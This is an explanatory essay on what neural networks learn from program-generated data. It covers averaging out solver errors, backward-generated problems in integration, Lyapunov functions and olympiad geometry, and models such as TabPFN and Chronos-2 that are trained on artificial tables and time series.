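None of these studies examines a chess engine or an equation solver, but their results suggest what to expect. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input with the same settings. If it gets a problem wrong, it gets it wrong every time, so a thousand runs produce a thousand identical votes. A perfect model of the program gives the error a probability of 1, and lowering the temperature changes nothing. (Training problems built backwards from known solutions avoid this limit, because the program never has to solve them.)

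Stockfish made a systematic error when it misjudged the fortress for over 100 moves. Adding more games by the same version of Stockfish to a corpus would only repeat the misjudgement.

Programs that use random numbers are more promising. A traffic simulator might estimate a journey time by simulating random traffic, with results that vary by about 2 minutes from run to run and are also 1 minute too long on average. If b is the systematic error and σ the typical random error, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of

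b² + σ²/n

The typical error of one run is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 minutes. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to √(1 + 0.04), or about 1.02 minutes. A model that learned the average from many runs could therefore be about twice as accurate as a single run, but it would keep the systematic error of 1 minute.

A time limit can also make a program's errors vary, because a search may get further on one computer than on another. ChessBench's labels came from 50-millisecond searches, so some of their errors probably varied in this way. Other errors would probably recur in every search. If a sacrifice pays off only after 15 moves, for example, every short search may miss the payoff and reject the move.

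Several different programs can correct one another's errors even if each is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in a small artificial experiment with five sources, each of which sorted points into ten classes by a fixed rule that was a slightly different distortion of the true one. They trained a simple model on 10,000 points, each labelled by a randomly chosen source. At low temperature, the model beat the best source when the distortions were large enough to make the sources disagree. Real programs may be less independent. For example, three equation solvers that call the same faulty library would share the library's errors and couldn't correct them.

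### Students that surpassed a program

Few direct tests exist of whether a network can surpass the program that trained it, and these don't show a language model surpassing a program that was already better than people. They do show that a network can correct a deterministic program by smoothing out its errors across different inputs, not only by voting. For example, a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and rounds to the nearest degree always gives 70 for 21 °C, although the exact answer is 69.8. A straight line fitted to the program's output over a wide range of temperatures can't follow the rounding, so its value at 21 °C is very close to 69.8. This works because the true relation is a straight line and the rounding errors go in both directions.

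Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, found such an effect with programs that solve the equations of physics. They trained networks to predict the next state of a system from the current one, using only the output of inaccurate solvers. Then they compared the networks and the solvers with a much more accurate solution. The solvers' errors were systematic. One solver, for example, gradually smeared out the shape of a substance carried by a current.

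On this problem, nearly every type of network, including a transformer, became more accurate than its solver after some steps. None did so on the first step, where training had taught them to match the solver, but their errors built up more slowly than the solver's over many steps. When Koehler and Thuerey changed the starting conditions to include wave patterns absent from the training data, only one type, a convolutional network, still beat the solver. It computes each point from its neighbours, much as each point depends on its neighbours in the underlying physics.

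In another test, the solver stopped each calculation before it had converged and therefore sent shock waves in slightly the wrong direction. For a limited number of steps, a network trained only on smooth states from before any shock had formed predicted the shock's path better than the solver did. Koehler and Thuerey stress that such results depend on the equation, the network, the starting conditions and how inaccurate the solver is. They also cite work by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned a simulation's errors along with its physics.

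The closest test with a language model comes from medicine. CheXpert is a program that uses hand-written rules to find 14 kinds of observation, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, in the text of X-ray reports. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the program's labels for about 190,000 reports. On 687 reports labelled by radiologists, BERT scored 0.755 and the program 0.743, where 1 is perfect. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

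BERT recognised an enlarged heart when a report misspelled "cardiomegaly" as "cariomegaly". It also correctly classified "cannot be entirely excluded" as expressing uncertainty, though none of the program's rules covered that phrase. In other cases, BERT made errors that the program did not. Both scored below a radiologist, who scored 0.805 when compared with a colleague.

The researchers then built a stronger version, CheXbert, by taking a model pretrained on medical text and training it first on the program's labels and then on radiologists' labels. It scored 0.798, clearly better than the program, but it had also learned from people. The advantage also depended on the test. When *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared the labels with what the X-ray images showed, CheXbert and the program performed about equally well.

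BERT probably handled phrases the rules didn't cover because it had already learned from ordinary text how people write. A general language model has the same advantage over a network trained only on a program's output, since the rest of its training text may contain information that corrects the program's errors. For example, it might learn from chess books that a fortress is a draw even though Stockfish doesn't evaluate it as one. But the books would have to outweigh the engine's consistent error, and Krestnikov's results suggest that this is hard when the error is common.

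## How can generated problems teach a model to solve what existing programs cannot?

If a program makes the same mistake every time, its output never contains the correct answer, and if it returns no answer to a problem, a model has nothing to learn from. For some kinds of problem, researchers can avoid both limits through backward generation, which means choosing a solution first and then computing a problem that it solves. For example, they can make a factoring problem by multiplying two primes and using the product as the question. Backward generation is useful when problems are hard to solve but easy to construct.

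### Integration from differentiation

In calculus, differentiation turns a function into a formula for its slope, and integration does the reverse. A program can differentiate any ordinary formula by applying a few fixed rules, but integration is much harder. A complete description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern integration software, takes over 100 pages, and the integrals of many functions, such as e^(x²), can't be written with the usual functions. A program can make an integration problem backwards by differentiating x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, then using the result as the problem and x² sin x as the answer.

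In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained transformers from scratch on such pairs, written as sequences of symbols. They made 40 million pairs backwards. They made another 20 million forwards, by giving random functions to SymPy, a free algebra program, and keeping those it could integrate. The final 20 million came from integration by parts, a rule that derives one integral from another. For example, once the integral of cos x is known to be sin x, the rule gives sin x − x cos x as the integral of x sin x.

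They then compared their networks with commercial algebra software on 500 problems of each type, including differential equations, which they had also built from chosen solutions. The figures are percentages solved:

| Solver | Integration | First-order differential equations | Second-order differential equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica (30 seconds per problem) | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
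| Matlab | 65.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Network, one answer | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Network, 50 candidate answers | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

In the last row, a program checked all 50 candidates and counted the problem as solved if any was correct. Checking an integral is fairly easy, because the program only has to differentiate it and compare the result with the original function. No people took the test.

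The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this an impressive accomplishment but thought the claim to outperform Mathematica was greatly overstated. He objected mainly that all the integration problems in the comparison came from the backward generator. Differentiation tends to make formulas longer. For example, sin(sin(sin(sin x))) contains four sines, and its derivative contains ten sines and cosines. The backward-generated problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, so the test mostly measured how well a solver handles very long formulas that happen to have short integrals. Davis thought the makers of Mathematica had understandably given such problems little priority.

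The test also left out much of what Mathematica can do. It had no answers that require special functions, such as Bessel functions, and no letters other than x, so the network could not be expected to integrate 1/(x² + a²), which a good high-school student can. It also excluded functions that have no elementary integral. Mathematica would usually stop without an answer or run out of time on these, but the network always writes an answer, and here it would be wrong. A program could reject the wrong answers by differentiating them and comparing the results with the original functions, but Davis pointed out that comparing two complicated formulas requires the kind of software that the network was supposed to outperform.

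Later work supports his caution. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight networks and reported that they solved 99.79 percent of its problems, but Mathematica solved 98.30 percent, so the gap was much smaller than in 2019. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) found that the original network, despite its nearly perfect test score, had trouble with slightly altered problems, combinations of problems and problems unlike its training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) adds that the training and test problems were far too similar.

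### Certifying that a system is stable

Finding Lyapunov functions is a better test than integration of whether a network can solve problems that existing programs cannot. Good integration software already existed in 2019, but nobody has a general method for finding Lyapunov functions.

A dynamical system is a set of equations that give the rate at which each quantity changes. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes, such as a pendulum with friction hanging straight down at rest. It is stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close forever. Checking this directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories forever. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one suitable function V is enough to prove stability. V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far from the equilibrium, and never increase along a trajectory.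 The pendulum's energy behaves in much this way, since friction can only reduce it. A function that meets these conditions everywhere is called a global Lyapunov function, and it proves that the equilibrium is stable and that no trajectory runs off to infinity.

Building a system around a chosen V is easy. Take V = x² + y² and any smooth function h(x, y), and let x and y change at the rates

x′ = −2x + yh

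y′ = −2y − xh

The rate of change of V is then

V′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = −4x² + 2xyh − 4y² − 2xyh = −4(x² + y²)

The terms with h cancel, so V decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, where x and y are both zero. This works because −2x and −2y move the system in the direction in which V falls fastest, while yh and −xh move it along a circle on which V is constant. If h is 5 + xy, the finished problem is x′ = −2x + 5y + xy² and y′ = −2y − 5x − x²y. The solver sees only these equations and has to find V. Here x² + y² is an obvious guess, but a system of five equations with a complicated V rarely has one.

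*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) automated this construction. The program picks a random V, finds the direction in which V falls fastest, and multiplies each component of that direction by a random nonnegative function. It then adds random sideways terms and simplifies the result. Without the multiplication and the sideways terms, a network could recover V by ordinary integration, a much easier problem.

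The simplification matters because a constructed problem can reveal its answer. Suppose a program makes a polynomial with the roots 3, 5 and 7. If it is written as (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7), a network would learn to copy the roots from the factors. Expanding it to x³ − 15x² + 71x − 105 prevents this. In the Lyapunov problems, one natural way of choosing the sideways terms would have left a recognisable factor in the equations, so Alfarano and colleagues chose them differently.

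They trained transformers from scratch on a million polynomial systems, with two to five equations each, and on a million others that included functions such as cosines. At test time a network proposed 50 candidates for V, and separate programs checked them. The networks solved nearly all new polynomial systems from the same generator and 87 percent of the non-polynomial ones.

The more important test used random systems rather than ones built from known solutions. Alfarano and colleagues first discarded those that a simple calculation showed to be unstable, leaving 60,412 polynomial systems with two to five equations. A network trained on constructed systems and 300 examples from a solver found Lyapunov functions for 10.1 percent of them. A conventional solver found them for 0.7 percent, and the best of three earlier AI tools for 2.1 percent, although those tools were designed to find functions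 that hold only in a limited region. On random non-polynomial systems, for which no conventional solver exists, a similarly trained network found functions for 12.7 percent and the best earlier tool for 3.5 percent. Nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable, so even a perfect solver might not score much higher. For non-polynomial systems, the checks guarantee the conditions only inside a chosen region around the equilibrium, so they do not prove that the function is global.

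Alfarano and colleagues also gave three polynomial systems each to 25 first-year master's students in mathematics who were taking a course on the subject. The students solved 7 of the 75 problems (9.33 percent), while the network trained with the extra 300 examples solved 84 percent of the larger set from which these problems came. This is weak evidence of superhuman skill, because the students were not experts, had only 30 minutes for all three problems, and did not get 50 guesses with a program to check them. The researchers had also selected the set because SOSTOOLS, an existing solver, could solve every problem in it. The network's real advance was on the random systems, which no person attempted.

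Researchers have continued to work on both the problem and the method. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) classes the transformer method as local search because that method does not guarantee the best solution. The paper's own method searches systematically for formulas that fit recorded trajectories. *FISolver* (2026) combines backward generation with reinforcement learning to look for first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant as a system changes. Removing the terms −2x and −2y from the example above would make V a first integral.

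### Finding the missing point

In geometry, the hard step is often to think of a point that isn't in the problem. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, splits the triangle into two with matching sides, so the two are congruent and the angles are equal. A deduction program can find all the consequences of a diagram, but it can't choose which of infinitely many points to add.

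*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system in which a network learns to propose such points through a variant of backward generation. None of its training problems were written by people. A program draws a random diagram, and a deduction engine works out everything that follows from it. Another procedure picks one of these facts and traces its proof back to the parts of the diagram it needs. Suppose the diagram contains both the triangle ABC and the midpoint D, so the engine can use D without having to construct it. If the proof uses D but the statement about the angles doesn't, the procedure removes D from the question and makes it the first step of the answer.

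From almost a billion random sets of premises, this process produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed an extra point. Trinh and colleagues trained a transformer with 151 million parameters from scratch on all of them, then trained it further on the 9 million. To solve a problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If that isn't enough, the transformer proposes an extra point and the engine tries again. Many proposals are tested in parallel.

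AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with extra points proposed by GPT-4, and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. By this comparison, the network let the engine solve 11 more problems than it solved alone, and seven more than it solved with the human-written rules.

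Later results suggest that the network contributed less than it first seemed. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined a deduction engine with an older technique that turns geometry into algebra. They solved 21 problems without any network, whereas Trinh and colleagues had credited the older technique with 10. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that hand-written rules solved 28. Differences in the engines and the amount of search may explain part of these results, but a trained network was clearly not essential on these 30 problems.

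AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry2, solves more problems and also relies heavily on its engine and search. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine over 300 times faster and new networks trained on about 300 million generated theorems. The system solved 42 of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while its engine alone solved 16. Without the full system's search, a network that gave only its most probable answer led to solutions for two of 26 problems that need extra points in the diagram. Sampling 32 answers led to nine solutions. No network wrote a complete proof by itself, although most of their individual steps were valid.

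General pretraining did not help much either. Chervonyi and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini model already trained on mathematical text, and it performed about as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch on the generated theorems. But the two models proposed somewhat different points, so together they solved more problems than either did alone.

The average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of the 50 problems, according to an estimate from contest scores, so AlphaGeometry2 is slightly ahead. That average describes talented teenagers working under a time limit, and the best of them do better. People also read the problems in ordinary language, while the first AlphaGeometry needed a person to translate each one into its notation. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 very hard problems that experts had nominated for the contest but the organisers had never used. Neither system has been shown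 to surpass the best people, although some of the experts and medallists who studied AlphaGeometry2's solutions described them as superhumanly creative.

### How constructed problems differ from natural ones

Problems made by choosing answers at random differ from those that people or other programs would pose. Lample and Charton measured the effect by testing networks on problems from a different generator. With 50 candidate answers, a network trained only on backward-generated integrals solved 99.7 percent of new problems of the same kind, but 27.5 percent of forward-generated ones. It had learned that an integral is usually shorter than the original function, and it failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x, whose integral is much longer. Adding the examples made by integration by parts to its training data raised its score on forward-generated problems to 56.1 percent, and adding forward-generated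 examples as well raised it to 94.3 percent.

Forward-generated examples made up a fifth or more of the training data in the last case, but a much smaller number can be enough. Alfarano and colleagues tested their networks on systems that a conventional solver had solved. Some of these had true Lyapunov functions, and others only had barrier functions, a weaker kind that may be zero away from the equilibrium. The researchers then added a few of the barrier problems to the million constructed systems:

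| Solver examples added | Lyapunov problems solved (%) | Barrier problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 35 |
| 30 | 75 | 61 |
| 300 | 83 | 89 |
| 3,000 | 85 | 93 |
| 30,000 | 89 | 95 |

Three hundred examples are only 0.03 percent of the training data. They can hardly have taught the network the subject, so they probably showed it how to apply what it had already learned to a different kind of problem. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, a much larger share of the data taught a model nothing. That result need not contradict this one, because each biography contained separate facts, while the rare and common examples here require closely related skills.

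Another way to obtain natural examples is to let the network solve some. Alfarano and colleagues took 1,000 random systems for which a network had found a verified Lyapunov function and trained the network further on them. Its success rate on new random systems with up to five equations rose from 9.6 to 11.9 percent. Using 5,000 such systems did not raise that rate further, and it lowered the network's score on the solver's Lyapunov problems from 84 to 72 percent.

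These tests measure how well a model does on problems from a different artificial source, because even the random systems came from a program. Of the three cases, only geometry used test problems written by people. None of the 30 IMO problems appeared among AlphaGeometry's training theorems, and only about 0.05 percent of the training proofs were longer than its average proof for those problems. The system still did well on them, but its engine applies the same rules to any diagram, so this success does not show how well the network would have done alone.

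### Correct answers without a solver

A network that copies Stockfish learns from an engine that has to solve each chess position itself, so the engine's mistakes become part of the training data. In backward generation, the program avoids the hard problem by differentiating a function instead of integrating one, or by building a system around V instead of searching for V. Every training pair is correct as long as the program carries out these easy steps correctly, so the network doesn't need to average out errors the way a network does when it surpasses fallible sources by voting.

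In Lample and Charton's experiments, SymPy could integrate only 30 percent of the backward-generated test functions. A network trained only on SymPy's solutions integrated 17.2 percent, including some functions that SymPy could not. A network trained on backward-generated pairs integrated 99.7 percent. The test favoured this network because its training problems were generated the same way, but SymPy could not have supplied most of these answers.

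Even with correct pairs, a network cannot learn to solve a problem that contains no pattern it can use, such as recovering passwords from their hashes. Alfarano and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, for some hard problems, backward generation tends to produce the easier cases. A high score on constructed problems may then be weak evidence that a model can solve the hard ones.

The network's answers are also not guaranteed to be correct, so these methods need a program that can check them. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* that most users of algebra software want to keep its guarantee of exact results. Most of the research they reviewed therefore uses machine learning to guide a conventional program. For example, one standard method for analysing polynomial equations divides space into regions, and in one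 small problem it produces either 13 or 89 regions depending on which variable it handles first. A network can choose the order, and if it chooses badly, the program takes longer but still gives a correct result.

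## What do models learn from artificially generated tables and time series?

Backward generation works because a program can choose an answer first and compute the question from it. Similarly, a program that knows a coin's bias can simulate a million tosses in a moment, but inferring the bias from a few tosses is harder, and for many realistic statistical models nobody can do this inference exactly. A program can instead pick a rule at random, generate data from it, hide one value and train a network to predict that value from the rest. After training on millions of these artificial datasets, the network can predict missing values in real data it has never seen.

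### How guessing a hidden value teaches inference

Suppose a program picks a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin five times and shows a network the first four results, and the network has to predict the fifth. After three heads in four tosses, the chance of heads on the fifth is 2/3, which is lower than the 3/4 observed so far. In a million such datasets, about 200,000 have exactly three heads in the first four tosses, and the fifth toss comes up heads in about 133,000 of those. Many of these coins have a probability of heads below 3/4, since even a fair coin gives three heads in four tosses a quarter of the time.

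The exact answer comes from averaging over every possible bias θ, weighted by how well it explains the tosses. A coin with bias θ produces a given sequence of three heads and one tail with probability θ³(1 − θ), so the probability of another head is

∫ θ · θ³(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the Bayesian prediction, the one that follows from the starting assumptions and the data by the rules of probability. The network never receives this formula. But if it gives heads a probability of 3/4 whenever it sees three heads and a tail, its average loss is 0.943 bits, whereas a probability of 2/3 brings the loss down to 0.918 bits, the lowest possible. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the network towards 2/3.

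Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved that the same holds for any procedure that can generate datasets. Write D for the visible data, x for the input whose output y the program has hidden, p for the Bayesian prediction and q for the network's. The average loss over all generated datasets is

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[H(p(· | x, D), q(· | x, D))]

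The right-hand side is an average cross-entropy, which is lowest when q equals p. The best possible network therefore gives the Bayesian prediction for every dataset the procedure could produce. Müller and colleagues call networks trained this way prior-data fitted networks, where "prior" is the statistical term for the starting assumptions.

The network can become good at inference even though the program that generates its data never computes a Bayesian prediction. As in backward generation, the program only has to do the easy part correctly, which here is simulating coin tosses.

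However, the prediction is only as good as the generator's assumptions. If the program had used only fair coins and coins with two heads, a single tail would rule out the two-headed coin, and the best prediction after three heads and a tail would be 1/2. A network trained on those coins would give the wrong answer for a bent coin.

The proof also doesn't show how close a real network gets to the exact Bayesian answer. Müller and colleagues tested this with Gaussian processes, a standard way of fitting smooth curves, because a formula gives the exact answer for them. They divided the range of possible values into bins, much as ChessBench does with win percentages, and trained a transformer to predict the right bin. Its average predictions and error margins were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer with more training datasets. When the smoothness of the curves also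 varied at random, there was no exact formula to compare against. In that case, the network's predictions had a lower loss than those of two standard approximations, and the network was over 200 times faster than the faster of the two.

Later studies found close matches on other problems, within limits. *Universal priors* (2026) used generators simple enough that the exact answer could be computed, and a transformer's estimates were very close to it. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to infer the hidden parameters of common statistical models. On real datasets, the results were about as good as those of the slow sampling methods that statisticians normally use. But in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), the transformer had more trouble matching the Bayesian answer as the data gained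 dimensions and the generator mixed more kinds of task.

### A network trained on 100 million invented tables

The best-known application is TabPFN, a transformer that fills in a missing column of a table. A hospital, for example, might want to use a table of former patients' test results and outcomes to predict whether new patients will recover. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained TabPFN from scratch on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025).

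To make a table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with arrows between points. It puts random numbers into the starting points and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow changes the numbers in a randomly chosen way, for example with a small neural network or a set of if-then rules, and adds some noise. One pass through the diagram gives one row. The program then randomly picks some points to be the table's columns and another to be the target, the column to predict. A column can therefore be a cause of the target or one of its effects, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Finally, the program distorts some columns, rounds others and deletes some values, so that the network trained on the tables also learns to handle missing values.

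TabPFN reads a real table in the same form. It receives the complete and incomplete rows together and, in one forward pass, predicts a probability for each possible value of the target without changing its weights. Conventional methods have to fit a new model to every table. The strongest of them for the past 20 years have been gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of if-then rules. CatBoost and XGBoost are popular programs for building them.

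Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with these programs and several others on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In 29 of them the target was a category, and in the other 28 it was a number. For each dataset, they rescaled the scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0:

| Task | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
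| Predicting a category | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

"Tuned" means a program spent up to four hours looking for the best settings. With its default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers, yet it beat every other single method, even after those methods had been tuned for four hours. It also beat AutoGluon, which combines many tuned models, by 0.939 to 0.914 at predicting categories. A tuned combination of TabPFN models overtook AutoGluon at predicting numbers after five minutes.

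The rescaling makes it hard to judge how much these differences matter. If the best method on a dataset is 91 percent accurate and the worst is 89 percent accurate, a method that is 90 percent accurate scores 0.5. A more informative result is that TabPFN matched the accuracy of default CatBoost with half as many training rows.

TabPFN makes predictions more slowly than a conventional model that has already been fitted. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds per prediction, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. Hollmann and colleagues expected CatBoost, XGBoost or AutoGluon to do better on larger tables and on numerical targets that change abruptly.

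### Larger tables and harder tests

Later versions can handle much larger tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that now develops TabPFN, describes a version that handles a million rows with up to 200 columns. Its training data was again entirely artificial and totaled over 8 trillion tokens. On the company's own collection of 13 large datasets, it beat decision-tree programs that had been tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) raises the recommended number of columns to 6,000.

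Another difficulty, besides size, is that new data may differ from the data the model has seen. Most tests choose the rows to predict at random, so those rows resemble the ones it has seen. In practice, a bank wants to catch fraud in next month's transactions, and a hospital may want predictions from a model that has only seen other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include Prior Labs staff, introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark for such cases with 142 real datasets selected by hand from 1,128. The paper compared three models of TabPFN's type with eight tuned conventional methods.

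The newer models won on small tables and on randomly chosen rows, and they were competitive at predicting later rows from earlier ones in tables of up to 100,000 rows. They lost on very large tables and on predictions for new groups, such as an unfamiliar hospital. The result for large tables is partly an artefact, because two of the three models did not run on tables above 100,000 rows, so the researchers gave them the score of a basic conventional method. The test used TabPFN 2.6, which came before the million-row version.

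TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, according to its developer, Prior Labs. But tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks remain ahead on large tables, new groups and later rows. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later rows. These figures are Prior Labs' own, and for some datasets it handled the groups slightly differently from the standard procedure. Another comparison, in medicine, states its result in its title: *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

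### What the generator leaves out

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes rival models trained only on artificial tables, says that such a model works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the generated ones. Version 2.5 of TabPFN, for example, had trouble with rapidly oscillating data, and Prior Labs addressed this by generating better oscillations. The company also added tables with map coordinates, tables with rows in time order, and tables in which the rows to predict lie outside the range of the others. For version 3.5, it added tables in which the rows to predict belong to a new group, a case in which BeyondArena had exposed a weakness.

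A person therefore has to notice what is missing and write a program that produces it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes from the work so far that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. It describes a version of TabPFN that got better at predicting categories after further training on real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites another model, TabDPT, as evidence that training on real tables from the start can also be competitive. Artificial tables still have practical advantages, because they contain no private information and can't contain the answers to the tests.

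It is also hard to tell how much of TabPFN's progress came from better generators. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that version 2 changed both the generator and the network's design, so nobody can credit the improvement to the generator alone. The same is true of version 3.5, whose network has about four times as many parameters as the previous version's.

### Forecasting from invented time series

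A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a shop's daily sales. Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, is a transformer with 120 million parameters that predicts how a series will continue without training on that kind of data. The first report on the model, *Chronos-2* (2025), says that its developers combined a selection of real series with artificial ones and "relied extensively on synthetic data".

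Some generators build a series from simple parts, for instance by adding a weekly cycle and random noise to a rising trend. Others compute each value from the previous ones using a randomly chosen rule. Real series also influence one another, as when a rise in infections leads to a rise in hospital admissions two weeks later. To imitate this, a program mixes several artificial series so that they affect one another, either at the same moment or after a delay. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronos-2* that they needed artificial data for this because large public collections contain mostly single series.

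The researchers tested Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that some of them had helped to create. They measured how much each method reduced error compared with a simple forecast that repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. If the simple forecast is off by 10 units on average and a model by 6, the reduction is 40 percent. On average, Chronos-2's reduction was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of CatBoost, the best of the methods trained separately for each task, and 5.2 points larger than that of TimesFM-2.5, the next best general forecasting model. Chronos-2 also came first on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from another group, though not always by a statistically significant margin. It forecasts 100 series in under a second.

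The model was trained on both real and artificial data, so it is difficult to say which it learned to forecast from. Its ability to use related series is easier to trace. When Ansari and colleagues prevented the model from using them, its advantage over the simple forecast shrank by 4.1 percentage points. All its training examples of series that influence one another were artificial, so it probably learned this ability from artificial data.

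TabPFN is a cleaner test, because it was trained only on artificial data. A time series can be written as a table with one row per date, and forecasting then means filling in the last rows. In May 2026, a version of TabPFN-3 specialised for time series ranked second on fev-bench. TabPFN-3.5 has since beaten that version on the same benchmark without any special training for time series. Artificial data alone can therefore produce a forecaster close to the best available.

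Chronos-2 does worse than a specialised model in some fields. Ansari and colleagues had it predict river flow at 1,582 places in Germany from rainfall and other weather data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its median score was 0.68, while a group of networks trained on German rivers scored 0.90. Chronos-2 caught up only after fine-tuning on the same rivers. Without the weather data, it scored 0.15. It did better with consumer prices, where simple statistical methods are hard to beat. It forecast 110 categories of German prices more accurately than those methods, both 3 and 12 months ahead, when it could use related categories together.

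TabPFN and Chronos-2 are transformers, like language models, and they learn in a similar way, by predicting hidden values. But they take in only numbers and categories and return probabilities for other values, so neither can answer a question about why sales fell. Like the chess networks trained on Stockfish's output, they show what a transformer can learn when a program's output makes up most or all of its training data.

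### Numbers written as text

A general language model can also forecast without extra training, because a series of numbers can be written as text. After "10, 20, 30," the model might give "4" a probability of 0.9 as the next digit, and then give "0" a probability of 0.8 as the digit after it. The probability of 40 is their product, 0.72. Sampling many continuations gives a range of forecasts with their probabilities.

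When a model writes numbers as digits, the ordinary loss doesn't account for how far a forecast is from the true value. If the next value is 40, a forecast of 39 is much better than one of 31, but the loss treats the two errors alike because both get the first digit wrong. ChessBench reduced this problem by giving some credit to neighbouring bins, and Chronos-2 avoids it by predicting quantities directly. General models are also harder to test fairly than models trained on invented tables, because they may have read a well-known series on the web and remember how it continues.

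Language models can process tables as text in the same way, with column names and values written out row by row. *TabICLv2* calls this approach promising but says it performs worse than models such as TabPFN when there is enough data to learn from. Column names help when data is scarce, because a language model has learned something about how age relates to blood pressure before it processes any rows. TabPFN learned nothing about either from its artificial tables.

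Text has a clearer advantage when the input doesn't fit into columns. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how efficiently a computing cluster would use its resources under Borg, the system that distributes jobs across Google's clusters. The relevant information is in configuration files and system logs, which are long, nested and full of settings that differ from one cluster to the next, so turning them into a table is often impractical.

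Akhauri and colleagues instead trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to read this material as text and write the predicted number. Its mean squared error was 100 times lower than that of methods that use tables, so its typical error was about a tenth as large. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.9 on average and 0.99 at best, where 1 means that the predictions put everything in the right order. The model could adapt to a new task from only 500 examples.

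This is a strong result for a kind of text that people find nearly unreadable. But Akhauri and colleagues trained the network from scratch, so the result doesn't show that a general language model has learned to estimate these quantities from the logs in its training data.

### How people would compare

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with other programs, not with people, so any claim that it is superhuman is an inference. Their tests included five prediction contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete, but they compared TabPFN's default version with CatBoost's default version, not with the contestants.

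The inference is safe for an unaided person. A table with 10,000 rows and 500 columns has 5 million cells, and nobody can find the patterns in it by eye in 2.8 seconds or even a week. But ordinary statistical software surpassed unaided people at this long ago. A harder comparison is with a statistician who has CatBoost and a few days. Four hours of automatic tuning is a reasonable substitute for part of that person's work, but it leaves out knowledge of the subject. For example, a doctor may know that a laboratory changed its equipment in March and correct the measurements before fitting a model. Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN as one tool among several and say that the best results often depend on a data scientist's expertise.

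Forecasters also have information that a model may lack. In one of Ansari and colleagues' examples, a shop closes for a long period and its sales drop to zero. Chronos-2 predicts the reopening well if a column of the data shows when the shop will be open. Without that column, its forecast is very uncertain, whereas the shop's manager would know the date.

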